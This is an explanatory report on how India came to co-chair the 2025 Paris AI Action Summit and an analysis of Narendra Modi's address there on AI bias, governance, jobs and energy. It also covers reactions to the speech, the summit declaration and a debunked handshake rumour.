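# Narendra Modi's co-chairing of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and his speech there

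## How India came to co-chair the summit

Government leaders, company executives, researchers and campaigners met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit. It was the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit, and Modi gave the opening address to the leaders' session on the second day. India was the first country of the Global South to co-chair one of these summits. "Global South" loosely means lower- and middle-income countries, and India says it speaks for them in international forums.

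### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. According to Inc42's *India To Host Next AI Action Summit*, that meeting dealt with the safety and potential risks of "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems of the day. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, participants discussed managing those risks jointly through a network of AI safety institutes.

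Soon after Bletchley, Macron decided to hold his own summit. In March 2024 he put Anne Bouverot, an engineer and company director, in charge of organising it, according to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. On 5 February 2025 Bouverot told the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament's lower house that France wanted to make the subject of AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). France also had an economic goal of putting itself and Europe on the world map of AI. To counter the American and Chinese lead, Bouverot said, France was betting on its own talent and on open-source AI, whose developers publish the components for others to inspect, use and change.

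The summit's new name reflected its new agenda. USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing from a US-India business forum, noted that the title no longer included the word "safety", although the AI Seoul Summit's name had already omitted it. Safety remained in the programme under "trust in AI", one of five work tracks. The others were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers called safety and security central to trust and promised to take stock of the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made at the earlier meetings.

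*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accused the summit of turning to "boosterism" when it should have carried on the work begun at Bletchley. The French government saw a gap in participation. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, told deputies in March 2025 that France had invited countries from all over the world, beyond those that build the well-known models (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). By the organisers' count, only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. India, a large developing country with digital projects of its own to show, clearly suited a summit meant to include more countries.

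### The road to the announcement

France and India had been drawing closer for some time. In July 2023 Modi was guest of honour at the Bastille Day celebrations in Paris, 25 years after the two countries formed their strategic partnership, and the governments published a long-term plan, the Horizon 2047 roadmap. Their later joint statement uses that visit as a reference point for everything since (PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's website, 2025). That same month, the Indian IT ministry and the French economy ministry signed a memorandum on digital cooperation. It covered AI, high-performance computing, electronics manufacturing and digital public infrastructure, as Trisha Ray noted in an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Digital public infrastructure is the Indian government's term for shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange. India built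 such systems for its own population, the best known being the Aadhaar identity number and the UPI payment network, and now promotes the model abroad.

Macron returned the visit in January 2024 as chief guest at India's Republic Day. He and Modi met again at the G7 summit in Italy in June and at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November. After the Rio meeting, the Indian foreign ministry said that Modi had "welcomed the initiative of President Macron to organise" the Paris summit, according to an agency report carried by The Free Press Journal, *France To Host AI Summit On Feb 11-12, PM Modi To Join* (2025). In December the French presidency told reporters that it had invited 90 countries, including India, and was "working very closely with India in the run-up to the summit", according to another agency report, ThePrint's *PM Modi to attend AI Action Summit in France on February 10-11*.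 The article reports nothing from the briefing about India co-chairing the summit.

Macron set out his foreign policy for the year in a speech to French ambassadors on 6 January 2025 (Tidey, 2025, *To be respected by Trump, Europe must stop being 'weak and defeatist'*). He announced that Modi would come to the summit in connection with a state visit. Indian news agencies then reported that Modi would attend.

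The wording changed nine days later, on 15 January, when Chappaz came out of a cabinet meeting and said that the summit "will be co-chaired with India", according to Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story. This is the earliest known dated official mention of the co-chairing. A week later, the same phrase was on the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' page *AI Action Summit* (2025).

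No public account gives the date of Macron's offer or states whether Delhi had asked for the role. One sign of an earlier arrangement is that Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the Indian IT ministry, co-chaired the summit's working group on global governance with Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs. Singh also runs the IndiaAI Mission (Modi calls it the National AI Mission), a government programme that funds computing power, datasets, models and start-ups. Singh and Verdier wrote in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months, so it must have started around the summer of 2024. Their statement doesn't give the date of Singh's appointment, but if he was co-chair from the beginning, India had a special role in the preparations half a year before Chappaz spoke.

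Macron may have made the offer in 2024 and kept it quiet, or the two governments may have turned a working partnership into a joint chairmanship around the new year. In December the French presidency still described India as one of 90 invited countries, which fits the second possibility slightly better. This evidence is thin, since a press office may well hold back such an announcement.

### Reasons for the choice

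Macron publicly explained the decision on 10 February, in the speech that closed the summit's first day. He said that he and Modi had wanted to preside over the summit together because they both believed deeply in AI at the service of humanity. Switching to English, he said he was proud of a "co-leadership" that would "deliver this inclusive message" (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). This fairly general statement of shared values doesn't explain why India was a better partner than, say, Brazil or Kenya.

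His remarks to the ambassadors in January were more strategic. He said the summit would allow "a dialogue with all the powers", and listed the United States, China, the Gulf states and big emerging countries such as India. This explains why Modi was invited, but not why he was made co-chair, since the same argument applies to everyone on the list. The French presidency's comment in December that India mattered for its "potential to make a concrete impact on people's lives" also does little to explain why India was chosen as co-chair.

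Indian officials pointed to their country's record. LatestLY's *India keen on innovation-driven AI, its responsible use* (2025) reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, told reporters in Paris on 11 February that India had brought AI into the work of the G20, the forum of major economies, and had been "speaking up for the Global South" there. During India's presidency in 2023, the G20 endorsed what Inc42 quotes as a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" to AI. France later chose a similar tone for its own summit.

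India's other credential was its role in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body hosted by the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies. India and France are both members. Modi opened GPAI's summit in New Delhi in December 2023, when the body had 29 member countries, and India was its lead chair in 2024, according to Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. That year the members agreed on a renewed partnership that would admit more developing and emerging economies, Indian IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in a report by GPAI (2024). The French organisers of the Paris summit scheduled a GPAI meeting in an expanded format for 9 February, the eve of the summit, to agree on an action plan for 2025.

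Participants in two India-France policy roundtables held around the summit cited India's G20 presidency and its GPAI role as examples of Indian leadership, according to *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, a summary published by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India. Macron mentioned neither when he explained the co-chairing on 10 February, though both make the choice of India easy to understand.

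Ray attributed the invitation to the widening scope of the bilateral partnership and to growing agreement between India and the European Union on how to regulate digital markets. The EU had brought its Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act into full effect in early 2024. In June of that year, the French competition authority warned that a handful of companies controlled generative AI at every level, from data and chips to applications. Meanwhile, India's competition commission was considering an Indian version of the Digital Markets Act, and the IT ministry a Digital India Act with rules on ethical AI.

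The second half of Ray's argument concerns technological independence. She noted that India had fared poorly under Washington's new framework for exporting advanced AI technology and was looking for a cheaper route of its own. The IndiaAI Mission had just called for proposals to build Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other applications run on. The national budget gave the mission 2,000 crore rupees, about $230 million.

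The part about independence is more convincing. French officials spoke repeatedly of sovereignty in the months around the summit, and the press kit included a promise to give developing countries access to AI that would preserve their "strategic independence and sovereignty". The agreement on regulation was weaker than it sounds. Ray was describing Indian drafts and deliberations, while Macron, in his speech of 10 February, called for simpler European rules and for Europe to "synchronize with the rest of the world".

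Other analysts attributed the choice to geopolitics. Sylvia Malinbaum, who heads research on India at the French institute Ifri, told Pene-Lassus, for *India's Modi heads to Paris as co-chair of AI summit*, that both leaders shared "values of independence and strategic autonomy". She compared India's non-alignment to the French idea of a "third way" between Washington and Beijing. She added that India may feel better understood by France than by other Western countries, partly because France has a relaxed attitude to India's nuclear programme. Her explanation is plausible and fits the history of the relationship, but it remains an outsider's inference. Macron was careful to put things differently, saying that he and Modi wanted to work in an open world "whatever the geopolitics will be", with American and Chinese companies, many of which were in the hall.

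### What the co-chair did

According to the AI Action Summit press kit, India helped prepare the summit by sitting on its steering committee and in all five working groups, and by co-chairing the group on global governance. Only its co-chairing of that group set India apart. Some 40 countries and international institutions were represented on the steering committee, and *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that Australia also belonged to the committee and the working groups.

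The governance group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Its task was to map what AI governance had to cover before anyone designed a framework for it. Singh and Verdier stressed that governance did not always mean regulation and could take the form of codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or open standards. They also reported that the group considered public infrastructure, open standards and the spread of skills just as important as texts and commitments. That conclusion is consistent with India's promotion of its digital public infrastructure, but the statement does not attribute it to the Indian side.

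The group's discussion of how to make different countries' standards and policies work together was "inconclusive". It also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on what the organisations running them declared. The group's rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those declarations.

Alongside this work, officials and experts from both countries held the two roundtables, one in Bengaluru on 25 January and one at Sciences Po in Paris on 10 February. Singh co-chaired the first and Verdier the second, each with a counterpart from the other government. Participants found that France and India held similar views on digital public infrastructure. Some saw sovereign AI models, which a country develops under its own control, as a natural step towards strategic autonomy, while others feared that they would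 fragment international cooperation.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, set out the government's priorities at a press briefing on 7 February (Ministry of External Affairs, *Transcript of Special Briefing by Foreign Secretary on Prime Minister's overseas visit*, 2025). India wanted people to design, deploy and use AI applications in a "safe, humane, responsible, and trustworthy manner". It was also concerned with inclusion and was trying to minimise a technology gap that Misri called in a sense inevitable. A reporter asked whether India would raise its reservations about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had unsettled the industry the month before. Misri would not say, replying that India would "pursue a positive agenda". He also named equitable access and data protection as priorities and warned that AI could perpetuate the existing digital divide.

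These aims were broad and included no proposal that another government would have had to accept or reject. Most of the briefing was about other things. After the summit, Modi would travel to Marseille, the ITER nuclear fusion site at Cadarache and then Washington, and reporters mainly wanted to know about Indians whom the United States had just deported in handcuffs.

France kept control of the organisation, choosing the venue and sending the invitations. Bouverot ran the preparations with five thematic envoys, who led the working groups, and the French foreign ministry coordinated other ministries' contributions. The organisers wrote in the press kit that "France is not going to the Summit alone", but the kit opens with an editorial by Macron and an introduction by Bouverot, and has no Indian foreword. Bouverot did not mention India in her opening remarks to the parliamentary committee six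 days before the leaders' session; an opposition deputy, Christelle D'Intorni, mentioned that France was organising the summit with India. Chappaz also left India out of her opening account of the summit to the same committee in March. It is unclear how much the Indian government contributed to the text of the Paris statement, the summit's non-binding declaration.

In his departure statement of 10 February 2025, published by the Embassy of India, Paris, Modi said he looked forward to exchanging views on a "collaborative approach to AI technology for innovation and larger public good". At the plenary session the next day, Macron invited him to deliver the opening address as co-chair, according to the embassy's *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Modi also gave a concluding address, and he announced that day that India would host the next summit.

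## What Modi argued on 11 February 2025

The Prime Minister's Office published the text of Modi's opening address, which is about 750 words long. In it, Modi named no companies and no countries other than India and France, and his only statistic was the size of India's population. He began with bias, moved on to governance, jobs and energy, and finished with what India could offer.

### The left-handed writer

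Modi opened with "a simple experiment". He said an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if the same app is asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, it "will most likely" draw a right-handed writer, because right-handers dominate the training data.

This explanation is plausible but leaves out a step. Image generators learn from huge collections of pictures paired with descriptions. Only about one person in ten is left-handed, so most photographs of people writing show the pen in the right hand. *Why AI Can't Show A Left-Handed Person, But Can Fake History* (Rizwan, 2025), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, quotes the digital anthropologist Himanshu Pandey as saying that datasets often overlook which hand a person uses. A generator therefore learns to connect writing with the right hand, but few of its training pictures connect the words "left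 hand" with what they mean, so adding those words to a prompt does little to change the default.

Some generators may also have trouble telling left from right, which training on more pictures of left-handers would not necessarily fix. The introduction to *Have we unified image generation and understanding yet?* (2025), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, gives this confusion as an example of the spatial mistakes the model may make.

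Reporters tested Modi's claim within days. In *PM Modi pointed out an AI flaw*, D'Cruze (2025), writing for the magazine Business Today, asked ChatGPT for a left-handed writer and got a right-handed one. A request for someone writing with both hands also produced a person using the right. The photography site PetaPixel tried three tools in *Indian Prime Minister Says AI Can't Generate Images of Left-Handed People Writing*. DALL-E, the generator inside ChatGPT, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 each drew a right-handed writer, and X's Grok made four pictures, all of right-handers. PetaPixel also searched Google Images and the stock photo library Shutterstock for people writing and found no left-handers. BOOM reported the same failure in Meta AI and ChatGPT nine days after the speech.

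The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported one exception, in which a technology influencer got a correct picture of a left-handed writer from what NDTV called "local AI", while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all failed. All of these were quick trials without success rates. They support Modi's "most likely" better than they support PetaPixel's conclusion that image generators "will not make" such pictures.

Image generators have improved a great deal since then. Soon after the speech, according to Windows Central, ChatGPT's new image tool drew a wine glass filled to the brim, which earlier generators had famously failed to do. In July 2025 the computer scientist Ernest Davis repeated 17 requests for unusual pictures, such as a rabbit with four ears, giving ChatGPT three tries at each. It failed four, down from 11 in November 2024 (Davis, 2025, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual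 object/body part specifications*). None of the requests concerned handedness.

The closest recent test of the same weakness uses clocks, which Pandey had also mentioned to BOOM as a similar problem. Watch advertisements nearly always show ten past ten, and image generators tend to do the same. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures. Two versions of GPT 2.5 got every clock right, while three other models set every clock to ten past ten. Describing the position of the hands in words did not help, but attaching a simple drawing raised the share of fully correct pictures to 75%. Setting three clocks takes more precision than putting a pen in the correct hand, and Cazzaniga did not test whether training data causes the habit. Still, the results suggest that the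 best generators would now pass Modi's experiment and that some others might not.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Google DeepMind researchers in November 2026, examines which hand people use in generated images when the user doesn't specify one. It found that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image shows a higher proportion of right-handed actions in sports, such as pitching a baseball, than in everyday tasks, such as writing notes or peeling fruit. It doesn't address whether the model draws a left-hander when the user asks for one. Failing to do so would be more serious than drawing mostly right-handers by default, which roughly matches the population, because the user would not get what they asked for.

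Modi used the example to introduce "many biases", and others matter far more than this one. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, gave five leading models 3,217 gender-neutral prompts and analysed about 2.3 million of the resulting images. Women appeared mainly in caring roles and men in technical or physical work, and the models showed too few women in financial scenes.

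Later in the address Modi called for "quality data sets, free from biases". Taken literally, that is probably impossible, because people disagree about what an unbiased dataset would contain. If one person in ten in a dataset were left-handed, it would match the world but might give a model too few left-handed examples to learn from, while an even split would teach the model better but misrepresent the world. The choice is even harder with gender, because accurate data on who works as a surgeon today also reflects past discrimination. Aarushi Gupta, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab, told BOOM that biases differ between countries, cultures and languages, so engineers cannot find them all on their own.

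Corrections for bias can also overshoot. In a small study, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL-E's pictures favoured women, and thought this might be because OpenAI was altering users' prompts behind the scenes. Developers could realistically be asked to document what their datasets contain and to test for specific biases that would do harm in a given use. That is a more modest demand than Modi's, but someone could check whether developers had met it.

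### Governance, access and openness

After discussing bias, Modi said that AI was reshaping politics, the economy, security and society, and was "very different from other technology milestones in human history". He said it was developing at unprecedented speed, people were adopting it even faster, and countries depended deeply on one another. He concluded that governments needed "collective global efforts" on governance and standards to uphold shared values, address risks and build trust.

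He then widened the meaning of governance beyond managing "risks and rivalries" to include promoting innovation, using it for the global good, and "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". Access is the most distinctive of these, because most people understand governing a technology as setting limits on it. If governance includes access, a country without data centres has a governance problem even when every AI system is safe, and richer countries share responsibility for solving it.

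Modi didn't rank these three aims, and they can conflict. Widening access to a powerful system also gives access to people who would misuse it, and rules that reduce risk can slow innovation. His only advice on these conflicts was to "think deeply and discuss openly".

Modi said the Global South lacks computing power, talent, data and money. These shortages are hard to fix separately. A country with money to buy chips also needs engineers who know how to use them and who don't leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Whatever the budget, a model has little to learn from in a language with few books and websites online. India fits this description only in part. Later in the speech, Modi said it had "one of the world's largest AI talent pools", so he was speaking for countries in need while presenting India as one that could help.

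Modi went on to say that AI could improve health, education and farming, and speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members have set for 2030. In the next six sentences, he described what "we must" do. These sentences are the closest the speech comes to a programme, although he never specified who "we" were.

One of the six was to develop "open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency". A developer can publish an AI system's program code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers a model has learned in training. A fully open-source system comes with enough of these for outsiders to rebuild it, and a licence that lets them do so. Many systems called open-source are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model but not the data used to train it.

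Openness can build trust because users no longer have to take the developer's word. A university can test a model for bias, and a hospital can run it on its own machines without sending patients' records abroad. Poorer countries also benefit because a foreign company cannot switch off a model they have already downloaded.

How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer publishes. To find out whether left-handers are missing from a training set, researchers need the set itself, not just the model's weights. Openness also doesn't remove bias. Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights are public, failed PetaPixel's test just as DALL-E did. But users can retrain an open model on better pictures.

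Open-weight models also carry risks that Modi didn't mention, because users can strip their safeguards and developers cannot recall the copies. Three sentences after calling for open-source systems, he listed "cyber security, disinformation, and deep fakes" as concerns to address, but he didn't say how to achieve both openness and protection. Freely available models can make all three problems worse, though many people think the benefits are worth that risk.

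Modi said "We must democratise technology", which could mean making finished products cheaper, helping more people build their own, or giving the public a say in how companies develop AI. His examples suggest the first two. He said that India had made digital commerce "democratic and accessible to all" and that it offered start-ups and researchers affordable computing power. He did not mention giving citizens a vote or veto over how companies develop AI.

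Modi also argued that technology should be "rooted in local ecosystems" to be effective and useful. In practice this would mean systems that work in local languages and draw on local data, with people nearby who can maintain and adapt them. An AI farming adviser trained only on American crops and able to answer only in English would be of little use to a smallholder in Bihar. This is the best-supported of his demands because, as with the left-handed writer, models do badly with things that are rare in their training data. It is also compatible with his call to pool resources, since several countries could pay for a shared model and each adapt it.

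### Jobs

Modi called job losses AI's "most feared disruption" but said history shows that work "does not disappear due to technology". Its nature changes and new kinds of jobs appear, he argued, so countries need to invest in training and retraining their people. JD Vance, the American vice-president, took up the point in his own speech that day.

Modi's argument depends on the unstated premise that AI will affect work as earlier technologies did. A few minutes before, he had called AI "very different" from those technologies. If it is, their history is a weaker guide to what will happen to jobs.

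He could reconcile his two statements by answering that AI differs in speed and reach but not in its basic effect on employment, and the passage about "unprecedented scale and speed" suggests that he had something like this in mind. But speed is a large part of what workers fear. If a trade declines over five years, rather than over the forty that would let older workers retire and younger ones choose something else, people lose their jobs in mid-career, and training programmes may prepare them for work that is also disappearing. Even if the total amount of work holds up, as he predicted, many of the people who lost jobs might never find equally good ones.

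A deeper problem is that a technology able to learn a wide range of mental tasks might take over the new jobs too. Earlier machines took over some tasks but left people better at many others, and new occupations grew up around those. Modi's argument depends on people keeping such an advantage, or on customers continuing to prefer them, but he gave no reason to expect either.

Retraining is sensible advice on either view, but it is expensive, and Modi had just listed money among the things the Global South lacks. He didn't say who should pay or which skills would last.

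### Energy and India's own example

Modi spoke briefly about energy, saying that AI's high consumption "needs to be looked into" and would require green power. He linked this to the International Solar Alliance, which India and France started together, and presented AI as the next step in their partnership. He also made the less common argument that sustainable AI requires models that are efficient in size, data and other resources, as well as clean electricity. Smaller models would help countries short of data, electricity and other resources because they can run on cheaper machines.

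To show what was possible, he said that the human brain composes poetry and designs spaceships on "less power than most lightbulbs". The brain uses about 20 watts. That is less than an incandescent bulb, which typically uses between 40 and 100 watts, but more than twice as much as an LED bulb as bright as a 60-watt incandescent one, which uses about 9. The brain still uses far less power than the data centres that run AI, which use millions of watts. But a data centre may be serving millions of people at once, so energy per task would be a fairer measure than total power.

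Modi then said that India's digital public infrastructure served more than 1.4 billion people "at a very low cost", and that the country had "unlocked the power of data" through its Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA).

DEPA is a framework that lets people share the records institutions hold about them. So far it is used mainly in finance. For example, a lender can request a loan applicant's records through a licensed go-between called an account aggregator, specifying which records it wants, why, and for how long. If the applicant agrees, the bank that holds the records encrypts them and sends them to the lender through the go-between, which cannot read them. The applicant can withdraw consent later.

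This is probably what Modi meant by "techno-legal solutions on data privacy", a field in which he said India leads. The software enforces limits that would otherwise only be written rules. It works well for an AI service that needs one person's bank or medical records, but it does much less to protect privacy in the training of large models, whose developers mostly collect text and pictures from the web without asking anyone. The legal part was also unfinished when Modi spoke, because India's 2023 data protection act had not yet come into force.

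He called this digital vision the foundation of the IndiaAI Mission. He also said that India led in AI adoption, was building its own large language model to suit its diversity, and had a public-private scheme for sharing computing power. He concluded that India was "ready to share its experience and expertise", but named no recipients, budget or date.

### Machines and human responsibility

Modi devoted two sentences near the end of his speech to the worry some people have about machines "becoming superior in intelligence to humans". He answered that nobody holds the key to humanity's future "other than us humans".

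Modi's claim that humans hold the key to the future makes better sense as a statement about duty than as a prediction. As a prediction, it assumes what it needs to prove, because people who worry about superior machines fear that humans might lose control of the future. His next line, about letting a "sense of responsibility" guide us, supports reading it as a statement about duty, since humans are building these systems and have to answer for the results. Someone who takes the danger very seriously could agree with all of this, but would want to know what responsibility requires, such as testing before release or limits on what developers may build.

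Modi didn't use the word "safety" in his address, although safety had been the main subject at Bletchley Park. He didn't discuss catastrophic accidents, military uses or the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the earlier summits. He didn't ask any government to accept a binding obligation, and his one mention of regulations concerned India's own digital infrastructure. He did mention poetry and lightbulbs. The five-minute length of the speech and a co-chair's reasons to avoid quarrels may partly explain the omissions.

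The official summary from the Embassy of India, Paris is even more selective. It covers global governance, access for the Global South and India's digital achievements, but leaves out the left-handed writer, jobs and machine intelligence. The Indian government evidently wanted diplomats to remember the parts about development and partnership.

### The closing remarks

Modi spoke again at the end of the session, in remarks of about 100 words published on narendramodi.in as *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* (2025). He said the discussions had shown "unity in vision and unity in purpose across stakeholders". This overstated the agreement, since the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement.

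Modi welcomed the decision to set up an "AI Foundation" and a "Council for Sustainable AI", congratulated Macron on both and promised India's "full support". The foundation was apparently Current AI, a new fund for AI in the public interest, and the council was apparently a coalition on AI's environmental impact. He didn't say whether India's support would include money or staff.

Modi's only request was to make GPAI "truly global" and more inclusive of the Global South's "priorities, concerns and needs". GPAI's members had already agreed in 2024 to admit more developing countries, a decision India had helped bring about as lead chair, so he was pressing them to carry it out.

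Finally, he said that India "would be happy to host the next Summit". The embassy's summary presented this offer as an announcement that India would host it.

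## How leaders, the press and analysts read the speech

JD Vance spoke a few minutes after Modi. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he thanked Modi for co-hosting the summit and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Introducing the last of his four points, on workers, he said, "I appreciate Prime Minister Modi's point." He added that AI will make people more productive and "will never replace human beings".

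Modi had claimed only that work would change rather than disappear. That could be true even if AI replaced many people in their present jobs, and his call for retraining would make little sense if it did not. Later in his speech, Vance said more carefully that "almost all" of the most immediate uses of AI supplement people's work. He also promised that America would have the best-trained workforce in the world, so the two men agreed on training.

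Their interests differed, though. Vance expected American workers skilled in AI, together with the administration's immigration policy, to attract companies that had moved jobs abroad. India is one of the main places those jobs went, so Indians probably held some of the jobs Vance hoped to win back.

Modi and Vance both complained about biased image generators. Modi's example was the left-handed writer, a failure he blamed on lopsided training data. Vance cited images of a black George Washington and female American soldiers in the First World War, and blamed people who used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". The two complaints conflict, because a developer who tries to correct for lopsided data may produce the kind of picture Vance mocked.

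Modi and Vance differed most clearly on governance. Modi asked for "collective global efforts" on governance and standards, while Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Free Malaysia Today's wire report *Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025) set the two passages side by side. Their positions were closer than this contrast suggests, because Vance also wanted international rules, as long as they encouraged the creation of AI, and Modi had said that governance included promoting innovation. The laws Vance attacked by name were European, and he did not criticise India.

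Modi and Vance disagreed more deeply about who should build AI. Modi wanted countries to pool resources and develop open-source systems. Vance said his government would ensure that the most powerful systems were built in the United States with American chips, and he offered other countries partnership. Such a partnership would give India access on American terms, which is less than Modi was asking for.

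Macron answered Vance later in the session, calling global rules part of "the foundation" that would allow AI to endure. DW reported that Vance had already left, so he presumably also missed Modi's closing remarks about "unity in vision".

### The Paris statement

The signatories of the Paris statement agreed on six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; sustainability; and closer international cooperation. The statement covers only civil uses of AI. Its few practical measures are an observatory on AI's energy use, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and a platform for public interest AI, with India among the nine founding members.

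Most of Modi's themes appear in the summit's joint statement, including open models, energy and help for developing countries. This doesn't show that India put them there, since France had built its own programme around similar themes. The statement does not mention GPAI by name or list a summit in India among coming events, though Modi raised both in his closing remarks. The drafters may have finished before he spoke.

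The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population*, dated 11 February 2025, lists 58 countries, including India and China, as signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same list in English.

Press counts of signatories differ partly because the French presidency kept correcting the list. Another version with the same date, Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries. It names Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and includes organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. French officials also removed Montenegro and a duplicate entry for Sweden, according to Free Malaysia Today. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a figure of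 61 countries, which may include later signatures.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, although both had signed similar ones at earlier summits. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government also said it agreed with much of the declaration and denied that it was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

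The American government declined to give its reasons for not signing, the Law Gazette reported. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, apparently a repost of a Financial Times report. If the official was right, the United States was objecting to much the same thing that Modi had asked for in his speech.

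### Press coverage

Indian outlets covered the speech prominently but led with different parts of it. *Open-sourced AI, unbiased datasets are essential* (Aryan, 2025), a report in the newspaper Business Standard, put open-source systems and bias in its headline and the offer to host the next summit just below. Connected to India's *Paris Summit* (2025) also opened with unbiased datasets. *'We Are At Dawn Of AI Age...Need To Skill & Re-Skill'* (Mishra, 2025) led with skills and jobs. NDTV's *I Appreciate His Point* led with Vance's praise for Modi.

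Some accounts overstated Modi's point about jobs. NDTV reported that Vance had appreciated his point on "whether Artificial Intelligence can replace humans", a question Modi had not answered. Pawan Prabhat, a start-up founder whom Aryan interviewed, concluded from the speech that AI would not eliminate jobs. B Ravindran, head of the AI school at the engineering institute IIT Madras, praised Modi for calling for AI that would "augment humans". The text published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office contains no such call, and its nearest phrase is "people-centric applications". Ravindran said that Modi had been giving this message for years, so Ravindran may have been thinking of other speeches.

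Aryan also wrote "regulation" in places where Modi had said "governance", which wrongly suggests that Modi took a position on new laws. But the report included context that Modi left out: India had lagged in the AI race despite having one of the largest groups of users and developers.

International reporters paid Modi much less attention. An Associated Press report (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described a "three-way rift" between the United States, Europe and China without mentioning him or India. The BBC named India only as a signatory. There were exceptions, such as Pene-Lassus's Nikkei Asia story before the summit on Modi as co-chair.

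A handful of articles can't represent the world's press, but Sinha (2025) came to a similar view in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*, published on the website Tech Policy Press. Sinha wrote that India's role as co-host "largely went uncovered" and that even Indian journalists had not examined how the country's interests were represented in Paris. Modi, who quarrelled with nobody, probably drew less attention than Vance, who attacked European laws in front of European leaders, and the two major powers that refused to sign the summit's joint statement.

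### The handshake rumour

A false claim that Macron had snubbed Modi spread widely. A short clip from the leaders' session showed Macron walking along the seats, shaking hands with Vance and others but passing Modi, who seemed to hold out his hand. Accounts belonging to Congress, India's main opposition party, posted the clip as an insult to the prime minister. A post by a former president of the party's youth wing drew 1.5 million views, according to Alt News (2025), an Indian fact-checking site.

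The Russian state outlet Sputnik and users of the Chinese platform Weibo also shared the clip. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported the supposed snub as news, and the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune ran a report titled *French president ignores India's Modi at Paris AI Summit* (2025).

The fact-checker Alt News reviewed the Associated Press live stream, which shows Macron and Modi walking into the hall together about a minute before the clip starts. They had already greeted each other and posed for photographs outside. Macron sat down beside Modi less than two minutes after the clip starts. About five and a half minutes later, he called Modi to the podium, where they shook hands and embraced. Radio Free Asia's *Does a video show France's Macron snubbing the Indian leader at Paris* (2025) rated the claim that Macron snubbed Modi misleading.

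The fact-checkers differ on what Modi was doing with his hand, but neither of their explanations involves a snub. *Video claiming to show Macron snubbing Modi is misleading*, from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, concluded that Macron was reaching for someone seated behind Modi and that Modi mistook the gesture. Alt News thought Modi might have been offering to step aside. The Uttar Pradesh branch of Congress posted the clip again in July 2025, after the fact-checks, together with equally misleading clips of Modi with Keir Starmer and Angela Merkel.

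### What analysts made of it

Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council, argued that with India as co-chair, the nations of the Global South had become "architects of the emerging AI order" as well as participants. Critics had called their presence at Bletchley Park symbolic at best. In Paris, the African Union signed the statement, and public and private bodies in India, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile were among the backers of Current AI, a $400 million venture. On this view, a country can shape how the world governs AI by helping to choose the agenda and found the institutions, even if it doesn't build the most powerful models.

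Several passages in the speech fit this reading. Modi described access as part of governance, named what the Global South lacks and offered to share India's experience. But he proposed no new institution, rule or funding, so Ray's claim rests more on India's work around the summit than on what Modi said there.

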